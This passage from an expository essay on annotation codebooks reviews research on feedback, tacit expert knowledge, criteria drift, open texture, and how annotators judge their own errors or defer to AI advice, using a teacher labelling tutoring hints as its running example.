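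Staal and colleagues ran an experiment with 125 Dutch medical interns, 116 of whom finished it. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible diagnoses. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

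| Feedback | Share right | Average confidence (out of 10) | R² between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

The last column measures how closely confidence followed accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both kinds of feedback raised this score, though it remained low. The interns who got feedback became much better at reading X-rays and slightly more confident, so their accuracy caught up with their confidence. As Staal and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether the interns also got better at judging themselves.

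Feedback made no difference to calibration on difficult X-rays, with R² at 0.01 or 0.02 in every group. The test included only two difficult X-rays, so this result is shaky, but it agrees with earlier studies that Staal and colleagues cite. It is discouraging for labelling, because projects most need people to doubt themselves on difficult cases. Feedback also did not make the trainee doctors described earlier noticeably less sure of their wrong diagnoses.

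People also have to want the feedback. In a study that Dunning describes in his talk, business students took a test of emotional intelligence, learned how they had done, and could then buy a book on the subject at half price. Of those in the top quarter, 64% wanted it, compared with 20% in the bottom quarter. Dunning attributes this to ego, although students who do badly on such a test may care less about the subject. The chess players who overrated themselves did have years of excellent feedback on their results, but unlike weather forecasters and Shell's geologists, they had no reason to state a probability in advance and compare it with the outcome.

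### The feedback a codebook author gets

The teacher's position is closer to the doctor's than to the forecaster's. If her codebook has no rule for links to videos, each assistant will probably pick a label and move on. She learns about the gap only if someone asks or the assistants happen to choose different labels. Otherwise she has no reason to think anything is wrong and, like the doctors, may assume she has succeeded.

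The teacher is even less likely to discover the errors she is confident about. She checks the assistants' labels against her own, so an assistant who correctly labels a question as a hint is marked wrong. Rain doesn't depend on the forecaster's prediction, but the assistants' labels depend on the teacher's instructions. When they apply her mistaken rule about questions, they agree with her more often, which reinforces the error.

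Disagreement between the assistants is more informative, but no better than the barest feedback in the X-ray experiment, and it may be worse. The teacher learns that there is a problem with a message, but not whether the fault lies with an assistant, the codebook or her own idea of a hint. She would learn more if each assistant wrote a sentence explaining why they chose their label. The project's final results, such as whether students learned more from tutors who gave hints, will arrive months later and depend on too many other things to teach her anything about a particular rule.

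She could get feedback closer to what a forecaster gets. Before the assistants label a batch of 50 messages, she could write down how likely she thinks it is that both will give each message the label she would. The next day she could compare her estimates with their labels. After a few batches she would know how much to trust her sense that a rule is clear. This tests whether the codebook conveys her judgement, but her judgement could still be wrong. To check that, she needs labels from another experienced teacher who has never seen her codebook.

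## Why experts' written rules leave cases undecided

An expert's annotators can learn what she knows only from what she writes down or tells them. She leaves much of her knowledge unwritten, and for some cases she had none to write down.

### Where the gaps get in

For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021), Freeman, Hammel and colleagues interviewed 12 people on teams that build AI systems for reading medical images. The teams' guidelines ranged from two to 87 pages, but they were written in much the same way. A clinical specialist and an engineer drafted the questions and instructions. A few trusted annotators then labelled a small sample and reported what confused them, and the specialist and engineer revised the draft. One team also measured how well these annotators agreed, asked them how they had read the instructions for the images they disagreed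 about most, and repeated the trial until agreement passed a threshold. The teams trained a larger group and started labelling in bulk only after this testing.

This takes a long time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring project, much like the teacher's, in which two experts met weekly for six months to label messages, discuss disagreements and revise the codebook. Each codebook entry explained the label and gave examples, non-examples, and two lists of borderline messages, called near-hits and near-misses.

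An expert who drafts a rule leaves out what she can't express, what hasn't occurred to her and what seems too obvious to mention. Her experience may also come from a different task from the one the rule covers. A glaucoma specialist normally knows the patient's age, family history and eye pressure, but annotators in one of these projects had only a photograph of the retina, and ordinary clinical practice has no rule for judging the photograph alone.

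The trial then misses rare cases. Suppose one tutor message in 1,000 is a worked solution to a similar problem, so the teacher's 20,000 messages include about 20. A random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Even if one turns up, her two assistants may give it the same label, and nobody notices. If they pick labels at random, there is only about a 10% chance that they disagree over such a message in the trial.

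Coders can settle a case in discussion without adding the decision to their codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give an example from political science. Hunter (2025) wrote a codebook for sorting statements about European Council summits by whether they claim credit, share credit, shift blame or just describe the outcome. After several rounds of training and revision, Hunter's coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Independent coders who applied the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that the original team had settled some boundaries in training and conversation without recording them. The independent coders may also have had less practice, which could explain part of the drop. A team that measures agreement only among its own members can't tell how much of that agreement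 comes from the written codebook.

### What experts leave out when they describe their work

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. He added that a witness can convey much more of this knowledge when the police provide pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from, so how much people can tell depends partly on how they are asked.

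Researchers in surgical education have measured how much experts leave unsaid and how much of it an analyst can recover by asking better questions. They use cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which the analyst takes an expert through a task and asks about the decisions behind each step.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors colonoscopy, the passing of a camera through the large bowel. All three surgeons had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers later interviewed the same surgeons, used the interviews to list 26 steps and 16 decisions, and checked the films against the list.

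| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Any surgeon can put some of the omitted steps into words, such as getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. Deciding how hard one can push without causing harm is much more likely to be tacit knowledge. The list used to measure the omissions is also imperfect, because a single analyst drew it from the same three surgeons. It lacks anything that none of them could express even in the interviews, so they may have left out more than it shows.

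*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) used a better standard to measure what experts leave out. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and three others helped establish a list of 46 items for comparison. While teaching, the surgeons left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, though the list had only five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action just 13% of the time. In interviews, they described 20 of the 46 items unprompted and 31 with structured questions, which still left out a third of the list. A second unprompted attempt might also have recovered some of the 11 additional items.

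*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger improvement from a structured interview, but the result is hard to interpret because only one surgeon was interviewed. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert an emergency shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Those who did so unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate, but the surgeon interviewed may simply have been good at explaining.

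The three studies are small, the researchers are closely connected, and none of the surgeons was writing a codebook. The figure for omitted decisions is probably the most relevant, because judging whether a message is a hint is more like judging how hard to push than like moving the instrument. It is reasonable to expect the teacher to leave out much of how she decides, but these studies don't justify expecting a particular percentage.

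The omission rates are also weak evidence of whether the surgeons realised their descriptions were incomplete. A surgeon may know well that she does much of the procedure by feel. Sullivan and colleagues asked the surgeons whether they thought their descriptions were complete, but did not report the answers.

Clinical labelling teams run into the same difficulty. A specialist told Freeman and colleagues that one expert described diagnosing glaucoma as "I know it when I see it". In one labelling task, specialists answered questions about 11 features of the optic nerve before rating the overall risk of glaucoma. Like Polanyi's pictures of noses, the questions gave them something to choose from. The team could also analyse which features went with a high risk rating, and so learn something about the specialists' judgement that the specialists might not have been able to put into words.

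### What authors expect readers to fill in

Other gaps occur because the author leaves out things she could explain in a moment. She already knows them and can't easily imagine reading the rule without that knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) called this the curse of knowledge. In their experiments, people with extra information couldn't ignore it when predicting the judgements of people who lacked it, even when ignoring it would have earned them money.

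In her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often a listener would name the song. They expected listeners to succeed half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. The listeners heard the taps without the tune that the tappers were hearing in their heads.

People who write codebooks, like the tappers, mentally fill in information that their audience doesn't have. "Helps the student towards the answer" sounds complete to the teacher who wrote it because she supplies the rest as she reads. A program manager told Freeman and colleagues that in one pathology project, half the annotators read a question one way and half read it another, which made at least half of the dataset useless. The team concluded that it should have tested the guidelines first.

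Even a rule of a few words can leave cases undecided. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners set criteria for grading an LLM that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the LLM should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract Nike without the hash sign. The study's tool turned both versions into the same automatic check, which looked for the hash character and matched only what the second person wanted.

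Expert readers can make the problem worse by filling gaps in the rules from their own practice. A clinical specialist told Freeman and colleagues that the best annotator on a glaucoma project was an optometrist rather than a glaucoma specialist, explaining that people outside a field stick to the guidelines, while experts trust their gut and tend to disregard them. This is one person's anecdote, and the interviewers had asked people to recall times when they worried about label quality, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that a trial with fellow experts may be a poor test of what a codebook conveys, because those who share its author's training may fill in what she left out.

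### Criteria that change during labelling

A person who labels data may not start with a settled idea of the category, unlike a surgeon who leaves a step out of an explanation but still knows how to perform it. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category as they label.

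*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes a test in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37.

Carelessness could explain some of the changes, but slips of attention should move about as many pages into a category as out of it, and for six of the nine experts the changes were significantly lopsided. If an expert moved 27 pages in and 10 out, for example, they were probably applying a broader idea of the category than a month earlier. The test can't show which idea was better, or whether the expert noticed the change.

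Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling as a remedy. Someone deciding which pages are about cats would normally have two piles, "cat" and "not cat". With structured labelling, they can make named groups within each pile, such as "lions" or "cat posters", and later move, merge or split a whole group. People who used it revised their labels more and labelled more consistently than people with two plain piles. Putting the lions together ensures that they all get the same label, but not that the label is right. People can also use the groups to record doubts, such as whether pages about lions count as being about cats.

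*Consistency is Key* (2025) reports that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks, though that figure alone doesn't separate changed ideas from lapses of attention. Doctors who assess the same patient twice also apply different criteria, and they may do so for reasons they aren't conscious of, according to *Labelling* (2024), a set of University of Cambridge lecture notes. An author who hasn't noticed a change in her own criteria can hardly update her codebook to match.

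Shankar and colleagues found a similar process, which they named criteria drift, among their nine practitioners. Most began by asking the tool to suggest criteria, and eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions reflected what they wanted. After grading some of the LLM's outputs, five practitioners, all among those eight, wanted to add criteria because they had seen new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. They had mistaken an incomplete list for a good one, rather as people did with the shortened fault trees.

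Some of the drift was plainly discovery. One participant who graded before choosing criteria found rules that weren't in the LLM's original instructions. Other changes look more like compromise. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. They probably hadn't meant "most" all along; they relaxed the standard after seeing what the LLM produced. One of them also gave bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A project that measured only consistency would have counted these grades as good labelling.

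Shankar and colleagues studied nine people working briefly on an unfamiliar task, which is too little evidence for their general conclusion that criteria can't be completely determined before people judge outputs. The experts in Amershi's account specialised in machine learning, not in sorting web pages into someone else's categories. A teacher with 20 years' experience of giving hints may have a much more stable idea of what a hint is. But experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, because the clinical teams also found ambiguous cases that the first draft of their guidelines had missed.

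AI output is now often graded with a rubric, which is effectively a codebook. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tested whether experts' comments on particular texts could improve one. In five of six fields, the refined rubric covered more of the important criteria in a reference rubric than the initial version did, and coverage did not fall in the sixth. The refined rubric also contained slightly more excessive or inappropriate criteria on average. An LLM did the scoring, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but experts' comments on specific passages do seem to contain criteria that a first version lacks.

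Those reactions have to come from the experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an LLM split rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, and a panel of LLM judges scored items against them. The researchers then had certain clauses clarified without using human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. An LLM can evidently fill a gap in a rule with something definite that isn't what people meant. If the teacher let an LLM clarify her codebook, her assistants might stop disagreeing but all make the same mistakes.

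### Why new rules produce new exceptions

Adding a rule does not always close a gap for good. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research institutes about the rules for labelling what self-driving cars' cameras and sensors record. Teams were unsure about cases such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One interviewee said that trying to define unusual cases only uncovers more exceptions. Another thought it contradictory to want guidelines that are both concise and complete.

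*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) appears to draw on the same interviews, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence. One interviewee was unsure whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter. Another pointed out that nobody can write explicit guidelines for unknown scenarios.

The exceptions multiply because every new rule contains new words, which then need defining in turn. If the teacher adds that a worked solution to a similar problem is not a hint, her assistants have to decide how similar the problem must be, and whether a solution that stops one line early still counts as worked.

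New rules can still help, even when they raise new questions. Suppose the original codebook left 500 messages undecided, and a new rule settles 400 of them but raises a question about 40 others. The codebook is longer and has more exceptions, but only 140 messages remain undecided. Even if the interviewees are right that exceptions keep coming, they may be wrong to despair. Their own field is a hard case, however, because a mistake about a person in the road matters a great deal even if such mistakes are rare in the data.

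Gaps can also come from decisions about money, rather than from limits on what experts can foresee or express. Saeeda and colleagues describe a project in which a team skipped early planning to save money and later had poor coverage of unusual cases. The experts on that project might have thought of those cases if someone had paid for the time.

### Open texture

Explanations based on experts' metaknowledge assume that there was something to know. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt this in *Verifiability* (1945), where he argued that most concepts we apply to the world have what he called open texture. However carefully people define a word, they could meet a case that the definition doesn't settle. If a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it died, people might not know whether to still call it a cat, and no further study of how they use the word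 would tell them. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness, which more precise rules can remedy. No set of rules removes open texture completely, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that the people who made the rule didn't know which cases would come up, and so had not fully decided what they wanted. Until a toy car turns up, nobody has weighed the quiet of the park against the pleasure of the children who would drive it. Whoever rules on the toy car makes that choice and so makes the rule more definite.

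If Hart is right, a codebook can leave some messages undecided because nothing the teacher knows determines their label, not because she is unaware of what she knows. For these messages, *Co-DETECT*'s explanation that people miss ambiguous cases because they lack metaknowledge would be wrong, or at least incomplete. She might also have failed to foresee such a message, which would make it an unconsidered case as well, but foreseeing it would only have raised the question earlier without answering it.

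How often this happens depends on what counts as already settled. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that even hard legal cases usually have a right answer, which a judge can work out from the principles behind the rules. A codebook author can likewise ask what the labels are for. If the project's purpose settles a case, the answer was available to her even though she had never worked it out. Open texture then covers only the cases that the purpose doesn't settle, and sometimes the purpose is as unclear as the rule.

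Tai and Li make a similar distinction in their proposed audit for codebooks. A reviewer reads five to ten documents for each major type of disagreement between an LLM's labels and the reference labels. If the codebook is clear, either the LLM or the reference label is wrong. If the codebook is unclear, the reviewer asks whether clarifying the existing definition would settle the matter, or whether it would take a new criterion that the definition does not determine. Tai and Li revise the codebook only when clarification would be enough. They found such defects in both codebooks they examined, and their revisions reduced the errors in question on new documents, so at least some gaps in published codebooks are ordinary omissions. But a reviewer who didn't write the codebook could easily misjudge the other gaps, because what looks like a new criterion may be something the author has always known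 and never wrote down.

Disagreement among experts is also poor evidence of open texture. In the glaucoma project that Freeman and colleagues describe, specialists rated risk from photographs on a four-point scale, and one image received all four ratings. The boundary between "low" risk and the next level is a convention that someone could settle by decree. But whether the patient has glaucoma is a fact, and the photograph may not have contained enough information to judge it. According to the Cambridge lecture notes, a machine-learning system may not distinguish unclear boundaries from items that nobody can place, but unclear boundaries can undermine an annotator's confidence throughout the task. On another project, annotators struggled to judge from a single image whether a condition was present, and the team replaced "present" and "absent" with graded options such as "low" and "likely".

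Even if the objection is right, the teacher can know that her idea of a hint will leave some cases unsettled. She can't list them, but she can tell her assistants to bring them to her. Otherwise the assistants will decide these cases themselves, one message at a time, probably without realising that they are deciding anything.

### Four messages the "hint" rule leaves undecided

The teacher's rule says that a message is a hint if it helps the student towards the answer without stating it. Suppose her assistants can't decide whether four messages to a student solving 4*x* + 7 = 31 are hints.

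One case the teacher's written rules leave undecided is "You're close", which she counts as a hint only when the student has just switched methods. She has never noticed that she does this, so the gap in her rules comes from tacit knowledge. Someone could help her notice the distinction by showing her an example of each use and asking why she labelled them differently.

In another message, the tutor solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 in full as a worked example. The teacher says at once that this isn't a hint, because a hint leaves the student to find the method. She could have written that down on the first day if she had thought of it, so this is an unconsidered case. If she had thought of it but left it out as too obvious, the cause would have been the curse of knowledge.

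The student then says that the answer must be 5, 6 or 7, and the tutor replies, "It isn't 5 and it isn't 7." This leaves the student nothing to work out, although the tutor hasn't stated the answer. The teacher has read the whole conversation and still doesn't know how to label it. Her purpose, to find out whether students learn more from tutors who give hints, doesn't settle it either. Another experienced teacher could label it differently without making a mistake. This gap is due to open texture, and she has to decide and record her decision.

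The last message is "Yes, that one", without the student's message before it. No rule can settle a message with so little information, so the assistants need the missing text or permission to abstain.

The worked solution and the reply about 5 and 7 may be harder to tell apart than they seem. When the teacher says at once that a worked solution isn't a hint, she may be remembering a view she has long held, or forming one on the spot that feels like a memory. She could check by labelling a few dozen worked solutions of different kinds, then labelling them again a month later without looking at her first answers. If many labels change, and mostly in one direction, she was probably still making up her mind.

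## Whether annotators know which of their labels are wrong

Even with a good codebook, annotators will mislabel some messages. The teacher can't recheck 20,000 labels, but she could recheck a few hundred that her assistants doubted. The assistants can show doubt by giving a low confidence rating, answering "I don't know", or handing the message to someone else. Whether rechecking these labels finds mistakes depends on resolution, which here means whether the assistants doubt the labels that are wrong.

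### Handing pictures to an AI

Fügener and colleagues, whom *Co-DETECT* cites on metaknowledge, tested this with 449 online workers. Each classified the same 100 pictures and earned five cents for every correct answer. Some worked alone. Others could hand any picture to an image-recognition AI and earned the five cents if it was right. The researchers told these workers beforehand how accurate the AI was.

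The researchers also simulated the reverse, with the AI passing pictures to people. A third group classified every picture. The AI gives each answer a score that serves as its confidence, and where that score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person's answer counted instead.

| Arrangement | Share right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could hand pictures to the AI | 74.0% |
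| AI handed pictures to people | 87.0% |

The small gain from letting people hand pictures to the AI could easily be due to chance, and they would have done better by handing over all 100. If every picture had gone to whichever of the person and the AI was right, accuracy would have been about 89.9%. The AI's rule for handing over pictures achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement open to it, while people achieved about an eighth of theirs. In a later experiment with blurrier pictures, the AI got only 54% right on its own, but passing on the pictures it was unsure of still added nine percentage points, so its advantage didn't depend on being good at the task.

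These figures come from a manuscript that Fügener and colleagues submitted in 2019 and later revised. Their published article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), reaches the same conclusions. The AI used in the experiments is long out of date, but the results are still informative about how well people judge their own answers.

Workers could tell easy pictures from hard ones but couldn't judge difficulty among the hard ones. Of the 59 pictures that at least 70% of people got right, they handed over the harder ones more often. Among the other 41, difficulty made no difference, so they were about as likely to keep a picture that 20% of people got right as one that 60% got right.

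Koriat's account of confidence suggests a reason, though the experiment didn't test it. A picture that nearly everyone gets wrong probably looks like something else, such as a similar breed of dog, so the wrong answer comes to mind quickly and feels right.

### How much the workers knew

Fügener and colleagues concluded that people delegate badly because they lack metaknowledge. To rule out other explanations, they ran a second experiment in which 453 workers rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. They advised one group to hand over to the AI every picture rated below 4, and a computer did this automatically for another group. Both groups handed over about a third of their pictures, compared with 13% in a group without the rule. The advised workers were evidently willing to use the AI, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule.

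The certainty ratings show that the workers partly knew which of their labels were wrong. In the group without the rule, workers were right on 43% of the pictures they kept and rated 1, and on 87% of those they kept and rated 4.

A rough calculation shows what such ratings were worth. The totals from the first experiment imply that the AI was right on about 82% of the pictures people got right and 64% of those they got wrong. If those two rates hold at every level of certainty, handing over a picture would have had these effects:

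| Stated certainty | Person right | AI right (estimate) | Gain from handing over, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 72% | 29 |
| 2 | 52% | 74% | 22 |
| 3 | 68% | 76% | 8 |
| 4 | 87% | 80% | −7 |

So the rule was sound, but it could only help modestly. The groups with the rule handed about an additional fifth of their pictures to the AI. With a gain of 8 to 29 points on those pictures, overall accuracy should have risen by about 2 to 6 points. The actual gains of 1.9 and 2.7 points are near the bottom of that range, as one would expect if most of the doubtful pictures had a rating of 3. The result was disappointing partly because people have difficulty judging themselves, and partly because the AI also tended to do poorly on the pictures people got wrong.

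Any one person may still be worse at finding her own mistakes than the rise from 43% to 87% suggests, because the figures combine easy pictures with hard ones and good workers with poor ones. If the better workers were more certain of all their answers, accuracy would rise with certainty even if no worker could tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

Feedback didn't help in a 2021 experiment by Fügener and colleagues, who showed 141 workers the correct answer and the AI's answer after every picture. These workers handed over 12.4% of their pictures to the AI, compared with 12.0% in a group without feedback, and their certainty was still unrelated to difficulty among the hard pictures. But both groups got only about 54% right, far below the earlier groups, and the researchers blame carelessness during the pandemic. That makes the experiment a weak test, because people who aren't paying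 attention are unlikely to learn much from feedback.

If the teacher's assistants resemble these workers, the labels they give low confidence ratings are worth checking, because those labels are more likely to be wrong. But the most misleading messages won't necessarily have the lowest ratings.

### Showing people how an AI reasons

Information about how an AI reaches its answers changed people's confidence more than feedback did. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) gave some people charts showing how an AI's predictions depended on each piece of information. Nobody saw the AI's predictions for the cases they had to judge.

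In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four flats. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the real price. Agents who hadn't seen the charts expected to get 54.2% right and got 10.8%. Those who had seen them expected 43.7% and got 14.4%, so their overconfidence was 29.3 points instead of 43.3, but their skill was not significantly better. They also handed more flats to the AI, 54% instead of 41%, and the average error of the final prices was about €184,000, compared with €335,000 for the other group. If the AI had priced every flat, the average error would have been only about €114,000.

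Most of this change was a general loss of confidence, not a better sense of which prices were wrong. For the second experiment, von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance and asked them to predict whether borrowers had repaid their loans. This time people rated their confidence in each prediction. The researchers already knew from other participants which loans people tended to judge correctly.

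| | Share people get right | Confidence without charts | Confidence with charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easy loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

The charts reduced overconfidence, measured from people's estimates of their overall performance, from 11.8 points to 4.2. They also improved resolution, since confidence fell more on the hard loans than on the easy ones. But even with the charts, people were only 5 points more confident about the easy loans than the hard ones, although they were 34 points more accurate. People were already underconfident about the easy loans, and the charts made them slightly more so.

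Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues compare this to the illusion of explanatory depth. Seeing a different line of reasoning may make people notice something they had overlooked.

This could help the teacher who believes that questions are never hints. She might reconsider if she read a description of how an LLM recognises hints and saw that it counted some questions. But she might also lose confidence in a rule that was right. Von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation based on a spurious pattern could make people's self-assessment worse. Neither experiment tested what happens when the AI's reasoning is bad.

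### Collecting experts' doubts as data

Annotators' doubts can be useful to a developer even if no single annotator's doubts are very precise. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, used such doubts to predict when a medical AI was likely to be wrong, so that a doctor could check those cases.

Developers usually train a model on one final label for each item. Khalin and colleagues trained one set of models this way and a second set on the average of several experts' answers. If four of six experts say that the red cells in a blood sample have clumped and two say they haven't, the target for the second set is 0.67 instead of 1. For a yes-or-no question, they then calculated the uncertainty of an item as

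$$U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar{p})^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i(1-q_i)$$

where $p_i$ are the predictions of the $M$ models trained on final labels, $\bar{p}$ is their average, and $q_i$ are the predictions of the $M$ models trained on experts' answers. The first term is large when the models disagree with one another, usually because they have seen too few similar items. The second is large when experts would probably be split or unsure. It is 0.22 for a prediction of 0.67, and 0 for a prediction of 1.

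To test the method, the researchers removed the items with the highest uncertainty and checked how accurate the AI was on the rest. They scored each method by how far it fell short of a perfect ordering, which would remove every mistake first, so lower scores are better. On the blood images, the score was 4.28 with both terms from ordinary models and 2.18 with the models trained on experts' answers. On questions about medical research, which only two annotators had labelled, it fell by 9%, from 110.3 to 100.9. Using the two annotators' actual answers to the test questions reduced it to 66.1, but a working system wouldn't have those answers.

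Most of this information comes from disagreement between experts, not from doubt that an expert expressed about her own answer. The two can be partly separated for the blood images, because the six experts who labelled them could mark an answer as uncertain or abstain. Khalin and colleagues also calculated scores using one expert at a time. With only one expert there is no disagreement, so the second term reflects only her own stated doubt.

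The scores for the six experts were 2.49, 3.93, 4.69, 4.86, 5.03 and 6.64, where lower is better. The models scored 4.28 without any expert, so the doubts of four experts were less useful than the models' own estimates. Using all six experts together gave 2.37, only slightly better than the best expert alone. The more accurate experts generally gave more useful doubts. Six people are too few to establish a rule, but a project that wants to use confidence ratings should first check whose ratings predict mistakes.

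Like agreement between annotators, averaging can't reveal a confident error that everyone shares.

### What AI advice does to "I don't know"

An annotator who doubts a label also has to be willing to say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people become much less willing to admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer.

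The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI used in the experiments would nearly always be wrong. People could always decline to answer, and blanks and random typing also counted as abstentions.

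In the first experiment, people abstained on 36% of questions without an AI and on 6% when they could consult one. The AI sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had produced earlier. People then abstained on 44% of questions without the AI and on 3% with it.

In the third experiment, people's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. The share of questions they got right fell from 28% to 10%. So besides replacing blanks with wrong answers, the AI led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

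In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether people wanted it or not. Some participants also gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by abstaining.

| | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI advice, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
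| AI advice, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With money at stake, people who saw the advice lost an average of 6.5 cents a question, compared with 0.7 cents for people who didn't see it. The payments made them somewhat more careful, but they still abstained far less often than people did without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly when they followed the advice, because it was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Someone may know that she doesn't remember the uniform and still think that an AI probably knows. She has then misjudged the AI, not her own memory. The confidence ratings don't settle this either, because participants rated how sure they were of the answer, not whether they could have given it unaided. The experiments are strong evidence that AI advice makes people abstain less, but weaker evidence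 that it makes them worse at recognising their own ignorance.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) also reviews research that is closer to that second question. In one experiment, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and it stayed high after the AI was gone. In another study, help from an LLM raised scores on logical reasoning problems by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People may therefore overestimate their performance even when AI help improves it.

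These findings seem to conflict with the estate agents' loss of confidence, possibly because the agents saw how the AI reasoned but not its answers. People may doubt their own judgement when they see reasoning that differs from theirs, but feel surer when they are given an answer. This is only a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways.

### From film trivia to labels filled in by a model

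In many labelling projects, an LLM suggests a label for each item and the annotator accepts or corrects it. The last film experiment resembles this most closely, because the advice appeared before anyone asked for it. There are three reasons to expect a smaller effect in labelling.

Film questions test memory, but an annotator has the message in front of her, so she can see the mistake if the LLM labels "The answer is 6" as a hint. Suggested labels are also usually right, or the project would have little reason to use them. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test reliable advice, and they found that newer models often got all but the hardest film question right. Annotators see hundreds of suggestions, so they can learn what kinds of mistake the LLM makes, whereas the film participants answered six questions and, as far as the procedure shows, never learned which answers were wrong.

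But abstaining matters only on a minority of messages. An assistant should abstain on "Yes, that one" without the message before it, or on a link to a video she can't open. She has no answer of her own for these and can't check the LLM's, so she is in much the same position as someone trying to remember a uniform. The effect may therefore be weak on average but strong on the messages where it does the most damage.

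Suppose the codebook doesn't settle 300 of the 20,000 messages, and the assistants respond as people did in the first film experiment. They would abstain on 108 of the 300 without suggestions, but on only 18 with suggestions. The teacher would lose most of her evidence that the codebook has gaps, while agreement between the assistants would probably rise, since both would be accepting the same suggestions. She could check for this by giving the assistants some batches without suggestions and comparing how often they abstain. Asking them to choose a label before they see the LLM's might also help, though none of these experiments tested that.

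Payment probably matters too. Ten cents was enough to raise abstention from 1% to 7%, and an annotator who earns the same for every completed label has no such reason to abstain. If she has to explain each abstention and that takes longer than labelling, she earns less by abstaining.

### Wrong answers in an expert exam

When the teacher labels a few hundred messages as a standard for checking others, nobody checks her in the same way. Experts who write exam questions for AI systems are in a similar position, because their answers define what counts as right. Several groups have audited one such exam, Humanity's Last Exam.

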